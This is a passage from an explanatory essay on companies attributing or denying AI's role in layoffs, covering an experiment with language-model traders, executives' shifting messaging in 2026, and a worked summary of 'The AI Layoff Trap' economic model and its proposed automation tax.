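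*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) tested the effect of a layoff announcement's wording separately from the layoff itself. Language models acting as traders saw the announcement either as bare facts or with an explanation. The explanation raised the number of decisions to buy or sell from 120 to 195 out of 450. The whole increase came from the Mistral models, which bought 112 times with the explanation and 21 times without it. The Qwen and Llama models traded slightly less with the explanation, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Human investors may vary just as much in how they respond to an explanation, but the experiment didn't include any.

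### Reasons to play AI down

Brady (2026), in *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?*, suggests that some chief executives blame layoffs on AI because doing so pushes the remaining staff to adopt the technology. That is a motive for AI washing even if it doesn't affect the share price.

Companies also have a reason to hide AI's role from other audiences. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said publicly in 2023 that the company planned to pause hiring for jobs AI might soon do. Johnny Taylor, the head of the human resources association SHRM, told Fortune (2024) that IBM "got beaten up pretty bad" for this, and that other employers had decided to reduce headcount without announcing it. He expected many to do so by slowing hiring, and researchers later found the best evidence of displacement there.

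Companies also have to consider how customers will react. Clifford reports that when Klarna began hiring people again in 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it was "so critical" for customers to know that they could always reach a human. A company that needs to reassure customers of this gains little by boasting that it has replaced its support staff.

By the summer of 2026 the public had become gloomier about AI, and executives had begun to change their message. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026), published in August, cites a poll in which 61% of US adults expected AI to mean fewer economic opportunities for most people. Etsy, the online marketplace, said its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI". Microsoft said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles it had eliminated in July. Patreon, which lets fans pay artists and writers, denied basing its 20%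 cut on a belief that AI could replace people. All three added that AI was changing how they worked or what skills they needed.

Three companies don't establish a trend, but the monthly count of announced cuts is consistent with one. Employers named AI much less often from August to October, probably at least partly because executives had become less willing to mention it.

A company's denial that AI caused its layoffs is no easier to check than a claim that it did. Etsy's spokesperson told Axios that companies had to be specific about their reasons "if you don't want to be perceived as just one of the many". Once enough companies have blamed AI, a company can stand out by denying that AI played a role, and one that really had replaced people with AI could make the same denial.

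Public hostility discourages companies from blaming AI, whether or not the claim is true, because staff and customers get just as angry with a company that really replaced people as with one that only pretended to. It may therefore reduce the number of claims without making the average one more truthful. A deterrent that mainly affects false claims would help, such as requiring companies to publish how many customers' questions their AI answers.

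Companies can't easily tell investors one story and staff another, because employees follow earnings calls and internal messages leak. Axios reports that advisers therefore recommend giving everyone the same explanation. A company that most needs to please investors, such as one with a falling share price, has more reason to mention AI in that explanation, while one that is struggling to recruit has more reason to leave it out. The motive for AI washing is real, but it varies between companies and over time, so a critic can't assume it whenever a press release mentions AI.

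### "The AI Layoff Trap"

Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School doubts that even real savings from AI will benefit shareholders for long. In Market Briefs' account of the CNBC tally, he says the gain cancels out if every company uses AI to cut costs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) goes further, with a mathematical model in which companies replace so many workers with AI that they reduce their own profits, even though they all foresee this.

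In the model, several identical companies sell the same product. Each starts with one worker per task and chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. AI costs less than a worker, but it becomes harder to introduce with each further task. Workers who lose their jobs recover only part of their income, so they buy less of the product. The companies' owners don't buy it at all. In the basic version, wages and output stay fixed.

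The problem is that each company keeps all of its savings but shares the lost sales with its competitors. One set of the paper's illustrative values, scaled to a wage of $100, makes this concrete. AI does a task for $30, so replacing a worker saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of her wage elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the product:

$100 × (1 − 0.3) × 0.5 = $35 in lost sales

With seven companies, the one that replaced her loses only $35 ÷ 7 = $5 in sales, so it keeps automating until introducing AI to one more task costs $65. Together the companies lose the whole $35, so their combined profits would be highest if each stopped when that cost reached $35. If the cost of introducing AI starts at zero and rises by $1 with each percentage point of tasks automated, every company automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would have been most profitable for all of them. Their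 profits still rise, but by about $1.60 per task instead of $6.10.

A company that held back alone would still lose sales because of the others' layoffs. More competition makes the problem worse, while a monopolist would bear the full $35 and stop at 35%. If AI were equally easy to introduce everywhere and saved less than the sales it destroyed, the companies would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would replace all its workers, and all would end up poorer than if none had. Promising to hold back would not prevent this, because every company would still gain by breaking its promise.

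Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task would solve the problem if it equalled the loss that falls on competitors, which is $30 in this example. Retraining helps by raising what displaced workers earn. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change how much companies automate, because neither affects whether replacing one more worker is profitable.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the share of their income that workers spend on the product. Half is a reasonable figure for consumer goods as a whole but far too high for one industry. If the share were 1%, the lost sales would be $0.70, and the seven companies would automate only 0.6 percentage points more than was good for them. Most of the damage would fall on other industries, so even a binding agreement among the seven would hardly reduce it. If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs,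 companies automate too little instead of too much. That is unlikely, according to the paper, because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered lasting losses of income.

In this model, every layoff happens because AI takes over a task, and no company has to explain itself to investors who can't see the reason. A company that blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway isn't caught in the trap, because it hasn't automated anything. The paper's introduction takes some disputed announcements at face value, including Block's and the claim that Salesforce replaced 4,000 support staff. The mathematics doesn't depend on those cases, but they make the race to automate look further advanced than it may be.

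The proposed tax would also affect false claims if the government relied on companies' own statements to decide who owed it. A company that had merely overhired would then pay $30 for every layoff it blamed on AI, so it would probably describe the layoffs as restructuring instead.
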